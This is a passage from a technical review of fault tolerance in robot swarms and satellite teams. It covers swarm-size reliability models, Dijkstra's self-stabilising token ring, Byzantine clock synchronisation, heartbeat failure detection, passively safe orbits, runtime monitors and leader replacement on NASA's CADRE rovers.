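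The half-broken robot's signals correctly showed where it was, so its fault was not Byzantine. The healthy robots kept turning back because of the rule that holds the swarm together. Starling-1 had a similar effect in orbit when the three healthy satellites had to move towards it, though in that case engineers had decided the trip was worthwhile.

A robot that noticed its motors had failed could switch off its signals and become an ordinary obstacle. The team would then lose whatever the robot could still do, such as relaying messages. If the robot doesn't notice the failure, its neighbours have to detect it. A robot can in principle work out its neighbours' speed from its own speed and heading, but Shefi and colleagues point out that robots' estimates of their own motion are very prone to error.

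Many faults also develop gradually. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes dealing with them before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as waiting for a fault to become apparent. In a team that nobody can repair, this might mean parking a worn robot out of the way while it can still drive.

### Do more members make a team more robust?

Papers on robot swarms often assume that they do, because a large swarm has many spares. That is reasonable if robots fail completely and independently. Bjerknes and Winfield argue that it is wrong for half-broken robots, for three reasons:

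1. In their swarm, speed falls with the square root of the number of robots, so a swarm of 40 moves half as fast as a swarm of 10.
2. The swarm's diameter grows with the square root of the number, so the larger swarm also has to travel twice as far to leave a broken robot behind. Getting away therefore takes four times as long.
3. With four times as many robots, failures also come four times as often.

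Together, these effects make the expected number of new failures during one escape grow roughly with the square of the swarm's size. The researchers assumed that each robot runs for an average of eight hours before it fails, and that a swarm can cope if no more than a tenth of its robots are broken. On these assumptions, a swarm of 20 robots needs about 29 minutes to get away from a broken one. About 1.2 more robots fail in that time, and the swarm can tolerate 2. A swarm of 40 needs 59 minutes, during which about 4.6 more fail, but it can tolerate only 4. The model therefore puts reliability at about 90% for 20 robots and 50% for 40. If robots ran for an average of 24 hours before failing, a swarm of 70 would be about as reliable as the swarm of 20.

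The exact figures are not very reliable. The tolerance of one tenth comes from trials with only ten robots, the eight hours come from other researchers' machines, and the model treats every failure as the worst kind. But the argument depends only on larger teams taking longer to get free and suffering failures more often.

Winfield and Nembrini had found an even smaller best size with a simpler formula. Let p be the chance that a robot becomes half-broken and q the chance that it dies completely. If one half-broken robot is enough to stop the swarm, and otherwise it fails only when all its robots are dead, the reliability of N robots is

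R = (1 − p)^N − q^N.

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, reliability is highest at three or four robots, at about 99.6%. With 100 robots it falls to about 90%, because more robots might become the anchor. Winfield and Nembrini warn against taking this result too literally and still conclude that swarms are robust. Winfield's later paper with Bjerknes is more pessimistic. Millard (2016) likewise notes that adding robots can't solve the problems that half-broken ones cause.

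Software teams can also become too large. *SWARM+* (Thareja, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system in which software agents at three sites divide computing jobs among themselves without a central scheduler. When every agent had to consult every other, a team of 30 worked well, a team of 90 completed only about half its jobs, and a team of 110 completed none. The agents needed more than the 60 seconds allowed to reach agreement, so they kept giving up and starting again, which left the team in livelock. When 110 agents were divided into groups of about ten, each with a coordinator, they completed every job in the same test.

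Thareja and colleagues then gave the grouped system 2,188 jobs and stopped some of the agents after 90 seconds. Without failures, it completed 98.5% of the jobs before the test ended. It completed 98.1% after losing 10 scattered agents and 97.8% after losing about 18. When it lost 11 agents at once in what the researchers call a site outage, the figure fell to 95.6%. The outage left more jobs unfinished than the larger scattered loss because scattered losses leave some working agents in every group.

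The size of that difference is uncertain because results varied much more from run to run after the site outage. The outage was also milder than its name suggests, since it removed only 11 of the 110 agents at three sites, presumably one group and its coordinator rather than a whole site. The agents also shared a replicated database that recorded which agents were still running, and four satellites around the Moon would not have such a database.

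A small delay did far more harm than any of these losses. With 25 milliseconds added to each network hop, the 110 agents completed only 15.6% of the jobs, although none had failed. Each decision takes several rounds of messages, so the delays added up until agents timed out and started again. A radio signal travels about 7,500 kilometres in 25 milliseconds, so a widely spaced fleet running this software would need longer time limits from the start.

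## Can a team return to a correct state by itself?

Bad plans that spread and overloads that sustain themselves both leave a team in a wrong state after the original cause has gone. On the ground, somebody then resets the system. A self-stabilising team doesn't need a reset, because its members' ordinary rules bring them back to correct behaviour in a finite time, whatever they have in memory.

Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, introduced the idea. He wrote that the distributed systems he knew could stay in a wrong state for ever once they were in one, and usually did. The usual definition now has two parts, which *Efficient Heuristics and Machine Learning Approach for Fault Characterization* (2026) states formally:

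- **Convergence.** From any state at all, every possible run reaches a correct state in a finite number of steps.
- **Closure.** From a correct state, every step leads to another correct state, so only a new fault can end correct behaviour.

Ordinary software that works has closure, meaning that once in a correct state, it stays in one. Convergence, which means reaching a correct state from any starting state, is much harder because each agent can see only its own state and its neighbours', while correctness depends on the whole team. Dijkstra wrote that, as far as he knew, it had been an open question for over a year whether any interesting system could have both properties, and he then gave three that do.

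### Four satellites and one token

Suppose four satellites take turns to manoeuvre, and only the one with a *token* may fire its thrusters. If the token disappears, no satellite can manoeuvre again. If there are two tokens, two satellites may manoeuvre at once.

In Dijkstra's first solution, the token is not a message that can get lost. Each satellite stores a number from 0 to 3 and can read the number of the satellite before it in a ring. B reads A's number, C reads B's, D reads C's and A reads D's. These numbers determine who has a token:

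- A has a token if its number *equals* D's. When A has finished its turn, it adds 1 to its number (0 comes after 3).
- B, C and D each have a token if their number *differs* from that of the satellite before. When they have finished their turn, they copy that satellite's number.

A correct state has exactly one token. Suppose a burst of radiation corrupts all four memories, leaving the numbers 2, 0, 3 and 1. The table shows one possible sequence of events after that.

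| Move | A | B | C | D | Who has a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | B, C and D |
| D copies C | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | B and C |
| C copies B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | B and D |
| D copies C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B copies A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | C |
| C copies B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | D |
| D copies C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | A |
| A adds 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | B |

After three moves only one token is left, and from then on it travels round the ring. Dijkstra left the proof to the reader. For four satellites it goes like this:

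1. **There is always a token.** If B, C and D have none, all their numbers equal A's. D's number then equals A's, so A has a token.
2. **A always gets another turn.** While A's number stays the same, B can move at most once, C at most twice and D at most three times. After that only A can move.
3. **A eventually has a number that no other satellite has.** B, C and D have at most three different numbers between them, so at least one of the four is missing. Only A can bring it back, because the others only copy. A reaches it after at most three moves.
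4. **That number then fills the ring.** A cannot move again until D has the same number, which D can get only from C, C only from B, and B only from A. By then all four numbers are equal, and A has the only token.

Up to that point A moves at most 3 times, B at most 4, C at most 5 and D at most 6, so the team never needs more than 18 moves. In the example it needed only three moves because none of the others started with A's number, 2.

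Step 3 fails if there are too few numbers. With only 0 and 1, the team can start at 0, 1, 0, 1 with three tokens. If D, C, B and A then move in that order, the numbers become 1, 0, 1, 0, and there are three tokens after every move. Repeating these moves restores the original numbers, so the extra tokens can circulate forever.

Dijkstra assumed that only one machine acts at a time, which is unrealistic for satellites. *The R(1)W(1) Communication Model for Self-Stabilizing Distributed Algorithms* (2025) shows how to convert some algorithms designed under this assumption to run on machines that all exchange messages at the same time. The conversion requires synchronised clocks, which a fault may also have disturbed.

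### What the guarantee leaves out

At the start of the example, B, C and D all had permission to manoeuvre. If they had used it, two of them might have collided before the ring converged. Self-stabilisation guarantees safe behaviour only after convergence, so the satellites still need a separate safeguard, such as checking that the way is clear before they manoeuvre.

The satellites also can't tell when convergence is complete. B sees the same values, 2 at A and 0 at itself, both at the start, when three satellites have a token, and three moves later, when only B has one. *Early-Stabilizing Counting* (Lenzen and Loss, 2026) points out that self-stabilising algorithms can never stop running, so the satellites must use some electricity for messages even when nothing is wrong.

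The guarantee covers data but not the program itself. If a fault changes C's rule to "never copy", no number of moves will repair the ring. Lenzen and Loss suggest storing the code in more resilient memory, which protects it from radiation but not from programming mistakes. ROMEO's mistake in converting between reference frames was part of the program, so a self-stabilising version would have returned to the same wrong orbits.

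The guarantee also doesn't cover physical damage. The ring can recover from all 256 combinations of its four numbers, but not from an empty tank or a collision. If satellite C fails, for example, its number never changes again, and the token soon stops moving unless D starts reading B's number instead.

Finally, faults have to pause for long enough for the team to recover. Suppose a team of 100 satellites can work with up to 33 in a wrong state, and each satellite has a 1% chance of a memory fault in every round of messages. If a satellite recovers in 3 rounds, about 3 are in a wrong state at any time. If it needs 50 rounds, about 40 are, and the team fails even though every fault is temporary. Lenzen and Loss also make the general point that fast recovery helps to contain faults as well as to shorten them.

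### Limiting the harm from a single change

Plain self-stabilisation treats every disturbance as if it might have corrupted everything. When one satellite joins a healthy team, the team may therefore behave wrongly for as long as it would after a total loss of memory. In 1997 the computer scientists Shlomi Dolev and Ted Herman described *superstabilisation*, which also guarantees that a chosen safety condition holds while the team adjusts to a single change in the network.

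In the ring, the condition could be that there is never more than one token. Suppose the numbers are 3, 2, 2, 2 and a new satellite E joins between C and D with the number 0. B, E and D then each have a token. If E instead copies C's number before it joins, only B has a token. Designers also need to allow enough numbers for the largest team they expect, since Dijkstra's rule requires at least as many numbers as machines.

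*Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures* (2026) describes methods whose repair time depends on how many agents a fault affected, not on the size of the network. It also describes *strict stabilisation*, which tolerates agents with permanent Byzantine faults and guarantees that agents far enough away from them will eventually behave correctly. That could be useful in a swarm of hundreds of robots where each communicates only with its neighbours, but less so in a team of four satellites that all communicate with each other, because every satellite is close to the faulty one.

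### Agreeing on the time with a faulty member

Two satellites that must fire their thrusters at the same moment need clocks that agree. Near Earth they can get the time from GPS, but elsewhere they may have to set their clocks by one another. Researchers often start with *pulse synchronisation*, in which all working agents pulse regularly and at nearly the same time. A separate algorithm can then number the pulses.

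After a fault has scrambled every clock, a team without Byzantine members can recover easily. Each satellite simply pulses whenever it hears another one do so. But a single faulty satellite could then set off the whole team again and again. The obvious fix is to pulse only after hearing from several satellites, and Daliot and Dolev (2005), in *Self-Stabilizing Byzantine Pulse Synchronization*, describe two traps in it:

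1. The messages that satellites send when they pulse can be enough to set them all off again immediately. To prevent this, each satellite has to ignore messages for a while after its own pulse.
2. After a fault, a satellite's memory may contain messages that nobody sent. It may pulse because of them while the others are ignoring messages. A faulty satellite can then time its own messages so that the healthy ones stay out of step for ever.

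The underlying problem is circular because the healthy satellites need a shared sense of time to recognise a misbehaving member, but they need to contain that member to agree on the time.

Daliot and Dolev's solution works if fewer than a third of the members are faulty and every message arrives and is processed within a known time *d*. Within six cycles, the healthy members are pulsing within 3*d* of each other. With *f* faulty members, each cycle must be longer than (10*f* + 16)*d*. If one of four satellites is faulty and *d* is one second, the healthy satellites pulse within 3 seconds of each other, cycles must be longer than 26 seconds, and recovery takes about three minutes. If two satellites made Starling's largest permitted manoeuvre 3 seconds apart, their spacing would change by only a few metres. However, the guarantee applies only while the healthy satellites can all reach each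 other within *d*, and in lunar orbit the Moon may repeatedly interrupt their communication.

Clocks that start in a sensible state can be kept roughly together in a time that does not depend on the number of faulty members. Rybicki (2026), in *Self-stabilising approximate clock synchronisation requires linear time*, proved that when clocks start in an arbitrary state, the recovery time of any method that doesn't use randomness must grow in proportion to the number of faults the team is designed to tolerate. This holds even if faulty members only crash and no clock drifts. Whether large teams could recover much faster had been an open question for more than two decades. For a team that tolerates 33 crashes and keeps its members' pulses within one message round of each other, no such method can guarantee recovery within 14 rounds. This delay matters little if a round takes a second, but it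 is significant if signals take minutes to cross the fleet.

This limit applies to the worst case. Lenzen and Loss designed a pulse-numbering algorithm whose recovery time depends on how many members are actually faulty, so a large team with one faulty member can recover quickly even if its designers allowed for 33.

### Two proofs with holes

Daliot and Dolev's paper replaced part of an earlier protocol they had published with a colleague in 2003. In *Comments on the "Byzantine Self-Stabilizing Pulse Synchronization" Protocol*, Malekpour and Siminiceanu gave examples in which the earlier version fails. They found the flaw by applying the protocol to the simplest relevant case. Daliot and Dolev accepted the criticism. They had not considered every value that might be in a satellite's memory after a fault, which a proof of self-stabilisation has to do.

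Malekpour then ran into trouble with a protocol of his own. *A Byzantine-Fault Tolerant Self-Stabilizing Protocol for Distributed Clock Synchronization Systems* (Malekpour, 2006) gave a proof by hand for any number of faulty members below a third of the team. He also used model checking, in which a computer examines every state that a model can reach. The model had four members, one of them faulty, and about 4 × 10⁴⁶ possible states. Simplifications reduced this to 5 × 10²⁴, and the protocol passed the check.

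Larger teams were too big for the computer's memory, and here the proof was wrong. Malekpour (2009), in *A Self-Stabilizing Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant Clock Synchronization Protocol*, presents a simpler version and shows that it can fail with eight members, two of them faulty. In this protocol, a satellite that considers itself synchronised starts over if it hears that three others have done so. Suppose the six healthy satellites have fallen into three pairs:

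1. The first pair starts over. The second pair hears this from two satellites, one too few to react.
2. A faulty satellite sends the second pair a third message, so the second pair starts over as well.
3. The same thing happens to the third pair, and then to the first pair again.

The healthy satellites follow their rules and never synchronise, which makes this a livelock that a faulty member keeps going.

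When Malekpour let message delays vary by a single clock tick, a team of four recovered only if the faulty member sent messages less often. Without that restriction, the team needed six members to tolerate one faulty member.

Malekpour's *Verification of a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant Self-Stabilizing Protocol for Clock Synchronization* calls hand proofs error-prone and says that finding a counterexample by computer is easier than spotting the flaw in a proof. Two protocols published by specialists support this. But in his own case, the computer's result was correct for the four-member model and misleading about eight members. A team can lose members during its mission, so designers should check every size it might shrink to, with realistic message delays.

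### Going back to a stored copy

A more familiar way to recover is *rollback*, which means saving a *checkpoint*, a copy of the current state, and returning to it when something goes wrong. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) counts such snapshots as one way to achieve stabilisation. Unlike Dijkstra's ring, rollback needs a good copy and a way to detect that the present state is bad.

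In a team, the saved copies also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose B saves its state at 11:00. At 11:05 it tells A that it will watch patch 3, and A takes patch 3 off its own list. At 11:10 a memory fault makes B return to its copy from 11:00. B now has no record of that message, A still relies on it, and nobody watches patch 3. A could go back to 11:00 too, but it may have told C something in the meantime, so C would have to go back as well. One rollback can spread through the whole team. The members can avoid this by coordinating their checkpoints, but that takes messages and some agreement about when to save.

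A checkpoint can contain the error it is meant to remove if the fault happened before the checkpoint was saved. A satellite that restores an hour-old checkpoint has to measure its fuel and position again before it moves.

The agents could also reset themselves together. In one general method, each agent keeps checking its data against its neighbours'. If it finds an inconsistency, it starts a reset that spreads through the team and puts every agent into a prearranged starting state. If the reset procedure is self-stabilising, the team gets much of the benefit of an operator's reset.

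| Method | What has to be intact | Main weakness out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Self-stabilising rules | The program | Behaviour may be unsafe until the team has converged, and no member can tell when that is |
| Rollback | The program and a matching set of good copies | The copies may contain the error, and fuel and positions have changed |
| Rebooting one member at a time | The program and the other members' data | The others may pass the error back |
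| A reset that the team starts itself | The program and a safe starting state | Current plans are lost, and a faulty member may trigger resets repeatedly |

These methods suit different kinds of data. The turn to manoeuvre has no history worth keeping, so a self-stabilising rule is a good way to manage it. A month of observations needs a stored copy because it can't be recomputed from the neighbours' current state. Self-stabilisation has the advantage of working however many memories are wrong at once. In a 2006 talk about his protocol, Malekpour listed recovery from "massive correlated failures" among the reasons for wanting it. If a solar storm corrupted every satellite's memory, a majority vote would fail, but Dijkstra's ring would still recover because it can reach a correct state from any starting state.

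### Robots with little to remember

*Two-Robot Computational Landscape* (2025) cites self-stabilising methods for robots that repeatedly look around, compute a move and make it. It also cites many algorithms for robots that have no memory of earlier rounds. These robots have no stored plan for a fault to corrupt, so after a disturbance they continue from wherever they are.

Starling's DSA software replanned in every cycle, so an error in one plan would not have carried over to the next unless the inputs were wrong too. This resembles self-stabilisation, though nobody seems to have described the software that way. The flight did not test recovery from corrupted memory.

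Research on robot swarms has concentrated on faults that last until somebody repairs them. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) presents a method for detecting and recovering from faults that come and go, and reports no known earlier swarm method for doing this. The robots form temporary hierarchies in which some coordinate others. Unlike in Dijkstra's approach, the robots must detect a fault before they respond to it. This may be better for moving machines when a wrong move could cause a collision before the team returns to a correct state.

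## How does a team carry on after losing members?

Self-stabilising rules can correct scrambled data but can't replace a dead satellite. The remaining satellites have to detect the loss, work out what has failed, keep clear of it and share out its work. Each step can go wrong by itself, and an early mistake carries over into later steps.

### Noticing a silent member

Teams usually detect a lost member with a *heartbeat*, a short message that each member sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If a member's heartbeat doesn't arrive within a set time, called the *timeout*, the others treat that member as failed. A shorter timeout lets the team respond to a real failure sooner but causes more false alarms.

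Suppose each of the four satellites around the Moon sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and each receiver misses one in ten at random. The table shows what happens if a satellite raises the alarm after three, five or eight missed heartbeats in a row. The last column is higher because each satellite listens to the other three, making 12 listener-sender pairs.

| Missed heartbeats before alarm | Longest time to notice a death | False alarms per pair | False alarms in the team |
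|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | 8 a day | 93 a day |
| 5 | 50 seconds | 1 in 13 days | 1 a day |
| 8 | 80 seconds | 1 in 35 years | 1 in 3 years |

Each extra missed heartbeat required before the alarm adds 10 seconds to the delay and cuts false alarms tenfold if losses are independent, but real losses come in bursts. If D's antenna points the wrong way for two minutes, A misses 12 heartbeats in a row and raises the alarm under all three rules. A can reduce such errors by asking B and C whether they have heard from D. If they have, the trouble is in the link between A and D. If they haven't, D may be dead or may only have lost its radio.

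The team can act on suspicion alone when a step is easy to undo, so it can keep clear of D immediately and give D's next patch to another satellite within a minute or two. Moving a satellite into D's orbit uses fuel that nobody can replace, so that decision should wait for better evidence.

The silent member can also help by acting predictably. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a drone should fly back to base if it stops receiving heartbeats from the swarm, whichever side of the link has failed. Each drone has its own altitude for the return flight, so they should not collide even if they all turn back at once.

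### Working out who is broken, and how badly

A heartbeat shows only that the part of the machine that sends heartbeats is working. A robot whose motors have failed but which can still signal, like those that held back Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm, would keep sending heartbeats. Giacomossi and colleagues therefore have each drone broadcast individual ratings of "nominal", "degraded" or "failed" for its navigation, propulsion and communications. A separate device determines these ratings, because a crashed program can't report its own crash.

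If a member cannot diagnose itself, its neighbours have to do it. Suppose A and B test each other, for example by setting a calculation with a known answer, and each reports that the other failed. At least one of them is broken, but nobody can tell which. If a third member, C, joins the tests and only one of the three is faulty, the two healthy members pass each other and fail the broken one, whatever it reports. In 1967 Preparata, Metze and Chien showed that identifying up to *f* faulty members in this way takes at least 2*f* + 1 members. This assumes that everyone sees the same verdicts. If a faulty member can give different verdicts to different neighbours, the minimum rises back to 3*f* + 1, as for other Byzantine faults.

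A calculation won't reveal a badly aimed camera. Gupta, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Global Task-Aware Fault Detection Identification for On Orbit Multi-Spacecraft Collaborative Inspection*, compare what each craft contributes to the joint task with what it should have contributed. In their example, several craft photograph another spacecraft to reduce the uncertainty about its surface. A computer predicts each craft's progress over the next two orbits and then calculates

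score = |1 − actual progress / expected progress|.

A craft that makes 6 units of progress instead of 10 scores 0.4, and the computer reports a fault if the score is above a threshold.

The score also rises if a craft does better than expected. In one simulated case, a craft strayed from its orbit and this improved the inspection. The craft was still faulty, and a craft in the wrong orbit may hit another. Setting the threshold is harder than calculating the score. The researchers estimate it by simulating small pointing errors, and note that the method can miss faults if they simulate too few. The method also relies on one central computer, and two low Earth orbits take about three hours. Gupta and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

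Robots can sometimes identify a failed neighbour from very little information. Aina, Bagheri and Goldman (2025) tested this on physical robots in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments*. Three robots, each 32 centimetres long, carried pellets out of a tunnel just wide enough for two. A fourth robot lay switched off across the middle. The working robots could not communicate and had no advance information about it, but their touch sensors could distinguish a robot from a wall.

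Each robot keeps a tally of how often it has hit robots and walls at each point along the tunnel, and the tallies fade with time. Working robots move around, so repeated contact with a robot in the same place suggests a broken one. If the nearby tallies are *R* for robots and *W* for walls, the estimated probability that the obstacle is a broken robot is

e^*R* / (e^*R* + e^*W*).

If *R* exceeds *W* by 2, for example, the estimate is 88%. A robot leaving the tunnel pushes the obstacle towards the exit with this probability. A robot entering the tunnel tries to get past or turns back, because pushing would drive the broken robot deeper.

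For the first ten minutes, the method made little difference. After 30 minutes, the robots using it had collected nearly twice as many pellets as those without it. They had also moved the broken robot to a less obstructive position in two of three trials. Without the method, the working robots pushed it deeper in at least one trial. There were only three trials per method, and the reported statistical test seems to compare trials of the same method rather than the two methods. Aina and colleagues add that pushing fails if the broken robot is at the dead end of the tunnel, and that crowding makes larger teams harder to manage.

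### Orbits that stay safe without control

The broken member must not hit the others while the team works out what has happened. A drone can land and a rover can stop, but a satellite keeps moving, so designers can choose *passively safe orbits*, on which satellites do not collide even if control is lost. Three of Starling's satellites moved into such a formation in March 2024.

Suppose B follows A on nearly the same circular orbit and may slowly catch up. To prevent a collision, designers make B's orbit slightly elliptical, so that B swings between 200 metres above A's orbit and 200 metres below it on each lap. They also tilt B's orbit slightly, so that it swings 200 metres to each side. They then time the two swings so that one is at its widest when the other is at zero. If θ is B's position around the orbit as an angle, B's offsets from A's orbit are

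- height: 200 cos θ metres
- sideways: 200 sin θ metres

Since cos² θ + sin² θ = 1, B is always 200 metres from A's path and can drift past A without hitting it. If both swings peaked together, both offsets would be zero twice per lap, and B could hit A.

Passive safety gives the team a limited amount of time, though typically much more than it would have in a tight line. If drag or a leak lowers B's orbit by 50 metres, the smallest clearance falls to 150 metres, and if it lowers it by 200 metres, the clearance falls to zero. Uneven gravity, which has an especially strong effect close to the Moon, gradually changes the orbits and the timing of the swings, so they need occasional correction. A thruster that sticks open can push a craft off a safe orbit.

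### Monitors that overrule the planner

Coordination software can also endanger healthy members. It is often too complex for engineers to check every possible behaviour, so some designs add a *runtime monitor*, a simple separate program or device that overrides the main software when it breaks a fixed safety rule. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor thoroughly. ROMEO's limits on changes of speed were a basic form of this idea.

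In the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, the monitor has its own hardware and its own connection to the flight controls, so a flood of messages on the main network can't block it. They describe how it should respond when a drone with six rotors loses 40% of the thrust from one motor:

1. Within 50 milliseconds, the monitor detects the fault.
2. Within 100 milliseconds, it has switched the drone to a backup way of steering and limited its speed.
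3. Within 200 milliseconds, the drone has told the others that its propulsion is degraded.
4. Within half a second, the others have taken over its search area. The damaged drone becomes a radio relay, which needs little agility.

The second deadline matters most, because a drone that misses it may tip too far to recover. Giacomossi and colleagues estimate that the drone has 80 to 150 milliseconds. But their example figures for a worst-case fault come to about 93 milliseconds, slightly less than the 100 their design allows.

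They also calculate how reliable the monitor must be. They assume that the flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's own hardware has an undetected failure once in 100 million hours. To keep uncontrolled crashes below one in 10 million hours, the monitor must catch a share *C* of the flight computer's failures such that

10⁻⁴ × (1 − *C*) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷.

This gives *C* > 0.9991, a demanding target that allows the monitor to miss fewer than 9 failures in 10,000. The calculation assumes that the monitor and the mission computer fail independently, but a shared power supply could disable both. Nobody has built this system, and the study contains no experiment. The researchers intend it for drones of more than about 10 kilograms, since smaller ones can't carry the extra hardware.

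### Sharing out the work

In many teams, members bid for tasks and the lowest bid wins. Giacomossi and colleagues add a penalty for poor health to each bid. Suppose drone D is 100 metres from a search task and from a relay position, and drone A is 400 metres from both. If bids equal distance, a healthy D wins both tasks. If D's propulsion is degraded, its bid for searching becomes infinite, so A gets that task. D's penalty for relaying is 200, so its bid of 300 still beats A's 400. The team therefore keeps using a damaged drone for tasks it can still do, but it also has to check that the extra work does not overload the survivors.

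Sometimes no way of sharing the work is good enough. Sikka, Ravuri and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Bi-Level Optimization for Cooperative Orbital Transportation of a Rigid Payload*, simulated teams of 4 to 25 small spacecraft fixed to a large object, which they push to a new position in orbit. Each craft can push only within a limited range of directions, so that its exhaust points away from the object. When heartbeats stop or the object strays from its planned path, the team responds in three steps:

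1. It stops the object from spinning.
2. It identifies the faulty craft and removes them from the plan.
3. Each surviving craft searches for a new plan from different starting points, and all adopt the one that uses the least fuel.

If the remaining thrusters cannot produce the needed pushes and turns, the software reports that no plan exists instead of returning one that can't work. The simulation counts this as a failure, but a real team could use the report to stop wasting fuel.

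The researchers disabled one to three craft at a time, in 700 to 1,800 runs for each team size. Teams of four recovered in 54% of runs, and teams of 11 or more in 93–96%. Most failures in small teams were physical, because losing one of four craft removes a quarter of the thrust and may leave the other three unable to push in the right directions. Finding a new plan took about 29 seconds per craft, regardless of team size.

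Larger teams do much better in this simulation than in Bjerknes and Winfield's model, partly because the failed craft stop pushing and don't anchor the rest. The simulation also assumes that every surviving craft can pass messages to every other, directly or through neighbours. In the final step, a craft with a Byzantine fault could announce a plan with an impossibly low cost, and the others would choose it unless they checked the cost themselves.

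In other teams, the survivors first have to reconnect. *Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft* (Sikka, Shen and Mou, 2026) simulates spacecraft made of up to 160 identical spheres that can roll around each other. If a sphere stops receiving a neighbour's heartbeat signal, it sends a distress signal with the direction of the failure. Other spheres pass the distress signal on, correcting the direction for their own position, and roll towards the gap. A sphere may move only if its neighbours would stay connected by a short route without it, so the repair doesn't cause new breaks.

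When a random 30% of the spheres failed in branching structures of 160, only about 26% of the survivors were left in the largest connected group. The repair raised this share to about 93%, but it reunited all the survivors in only about 1% of trials because the last fragments were too far apart for any single move to connect them. When the spheres chose their moves at random instead of following the signals, complete reconnection was only about five percentage points less common. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from moving at all.

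The pattern of damage mattered more than the amount. When 20% of the 160 spheres failed, all the survivors rejoined in 38% of trials if the failed spheres were next to each other, but in only 10% if they were scattered. In the SWARM+ tests, by contrast, losing a group of agents together did more harm than scattered losses. Which pattern is worse depends on what the members do for each other, because a compact gap is easy to close but a working group is hard to replace once all its members are gone.

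### CADRE's leader and designated survivor

NASA's CADRE mission is designed to put three small rovers and a base station on the Moon as one team. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the rovers to map an area together and then drive in formation while their radars examine the ground below. Photographs from orbit are little help in planning routes because each pixel covers about a metre, more than the size of a rover (JPL, 2025).

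In CADRE, people on Earth set goals, such as a region to explore. An elected leader decides which rover goes where, and each rover finds its own way there. *Lunar Leader* (Albee, Bhamidipati and colleagues, 2024) presents an election scheme in which all the agents take part in choosing the leader. Nodes, the pair of satellites from 2016, used a simpler form of this idea in flight to choose which of them would lead.

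A leader is useful only if the team can replace it. Each rover records its own maps and position in a shared database, which copies them to the leader. The same data also go to a second agent, the *designated survivor*, as a backup. The name comes from the American official who stays away from major events so that someone in the line of succession survives a disaster. If the leader stops working or gets too close to its limits on power or temperature, the team replaces it as follows:

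1. The agents elect a new leader.
2. They stop every task that the old leader started.
3. Once those tasks have ended, they acknowledge the new leader.
4. The new leader makes a new plan for the whole team.

Stopping everything costs time, but it keeps old and new plans from mixing, as they did in Amazon's outage of October 2025.

The design still depends on diagnosing faults correctly. According to Adams and colleagues, the leader's list of usable agents comes from operators on the ground and from each rover's own fault protection. If a rover doesn't detect its own fault, people may have to remove it from the list. A leader can be replaced when it stops or reaches a limit, but one that keeps running and makes bad plans would meet neither condition. If the leader and the designated survivor fail together, the remaining agents keep only what they recorded themselves. The election also has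 to work despite dropped messages and clocks that drift apart.

*Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (2025) reports that JPL tested the planning system on CADRE's hardware, and Universe Today's *How CADRE Passed Its Autonomy Testing* describes the result as a pass. Success on Earth doesn't show that the team could replace a leader on the Moon, where heat and power can limit a rover. In September, Kanjumba (2026) wrote in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* that the launch was due in late 2026, on a mission called IM-3. The rovers are due to work for about two weeks.

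### Stop and wait, or carry on?

VISORS takes a more cautious approach than CADRE. Its two satellites will form a telescope, with the optics on one and the detector on the other, so neither can take over if the other is lost. Formation-level fault management can therefore concentrate on preventing a collision, and it always picks the most conservative response.

This rule suits a team of two, which cannot form a majority. If one satellite detects a reason to back away and the other doesn't, both back away without first determining which is right. But one faulty sensor can interrupt the mission repeatedly. If the message about backing away gets lost, one satellite will act alone, so the response should be safe even if the other does nothing.

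The case for stopping is that people handle unexpected faults much better than software does. No current onboard software for teams has come close to the human troubleshooting that rescued Proba-3's Coronagraph. Automatic recovery can also make things worse by expelling healthy members, as on the Space Shuttle, or by using fuel on the wrong remedy. If the team is stable, waiting keeps most options open.

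A team may have to carry on because it is not in a safe state. If an object tumbles while satellites are pushing it, they must respond immediately, and a dead robot in a tunnel keeps blocking the others. A machine may also be unable to reach a safe state, as when Proba-3's Coronagraph failed to enter safe mode. *MOSAIC* (2026), which describes a field test of a robot team modelled on prospecting for resources on the Moon, argues that robots must allocate tasks themselves when communication is delayed or interrupted. There is also an economic argument for autonomy. CADRE's project manager, Matthew Frost, says in NASA's *Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration* that it will reduce how often rovers have to "phone home". Kanjumba adds that an operation that needs constant supervision from Earth will not easily grow into a market.

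Much of the disagreement depends on how much of the mission a delay would use up. Suppose people would certainly solve the problem after a wait that uses up a fraction *w* of the mission, while automatic recovery works at once but ruins the mission with probability *q*. Automatic recovery is then better if *q* is less than *w*. For CADRE, a day's wait would use up about 7% of a two-week mission, so even fairly unreliable recovery software might be worth using. For a five-year mission, a day is about 0.05%, and the software would have to ruin fewer than one mission in 1,800 to be worth using. If nobody can ever help, *w* is 1, and almost any chance of recovery is better than waiting.

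A team can decide separately for each action whether to proceed or wait for approval. It could continue observing, which is easy to undo, but wait before using much fuel or permanently expelling a member. It also needs a rule for when no answer comes. Many single spacecraft carry a timer that starts recovery actions, such as switching to a backup radio, if no command has arrived for a set number of days. A team could use a similar timer to move from waiting to cautious work, but its members would have to agree that the time had run out.

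## How do researchers model such systems?

Whether a team should wait for help or act depends partly on how often its own recovery software would make things worse. Researchers cannot learn this by trial and error on a team that is already out of reach, so they use models, which are simplified descriptions from which they can calculate or prove what a team will do. One small example can show what researchers can prove with each main kind of model and what each kind leaves out.

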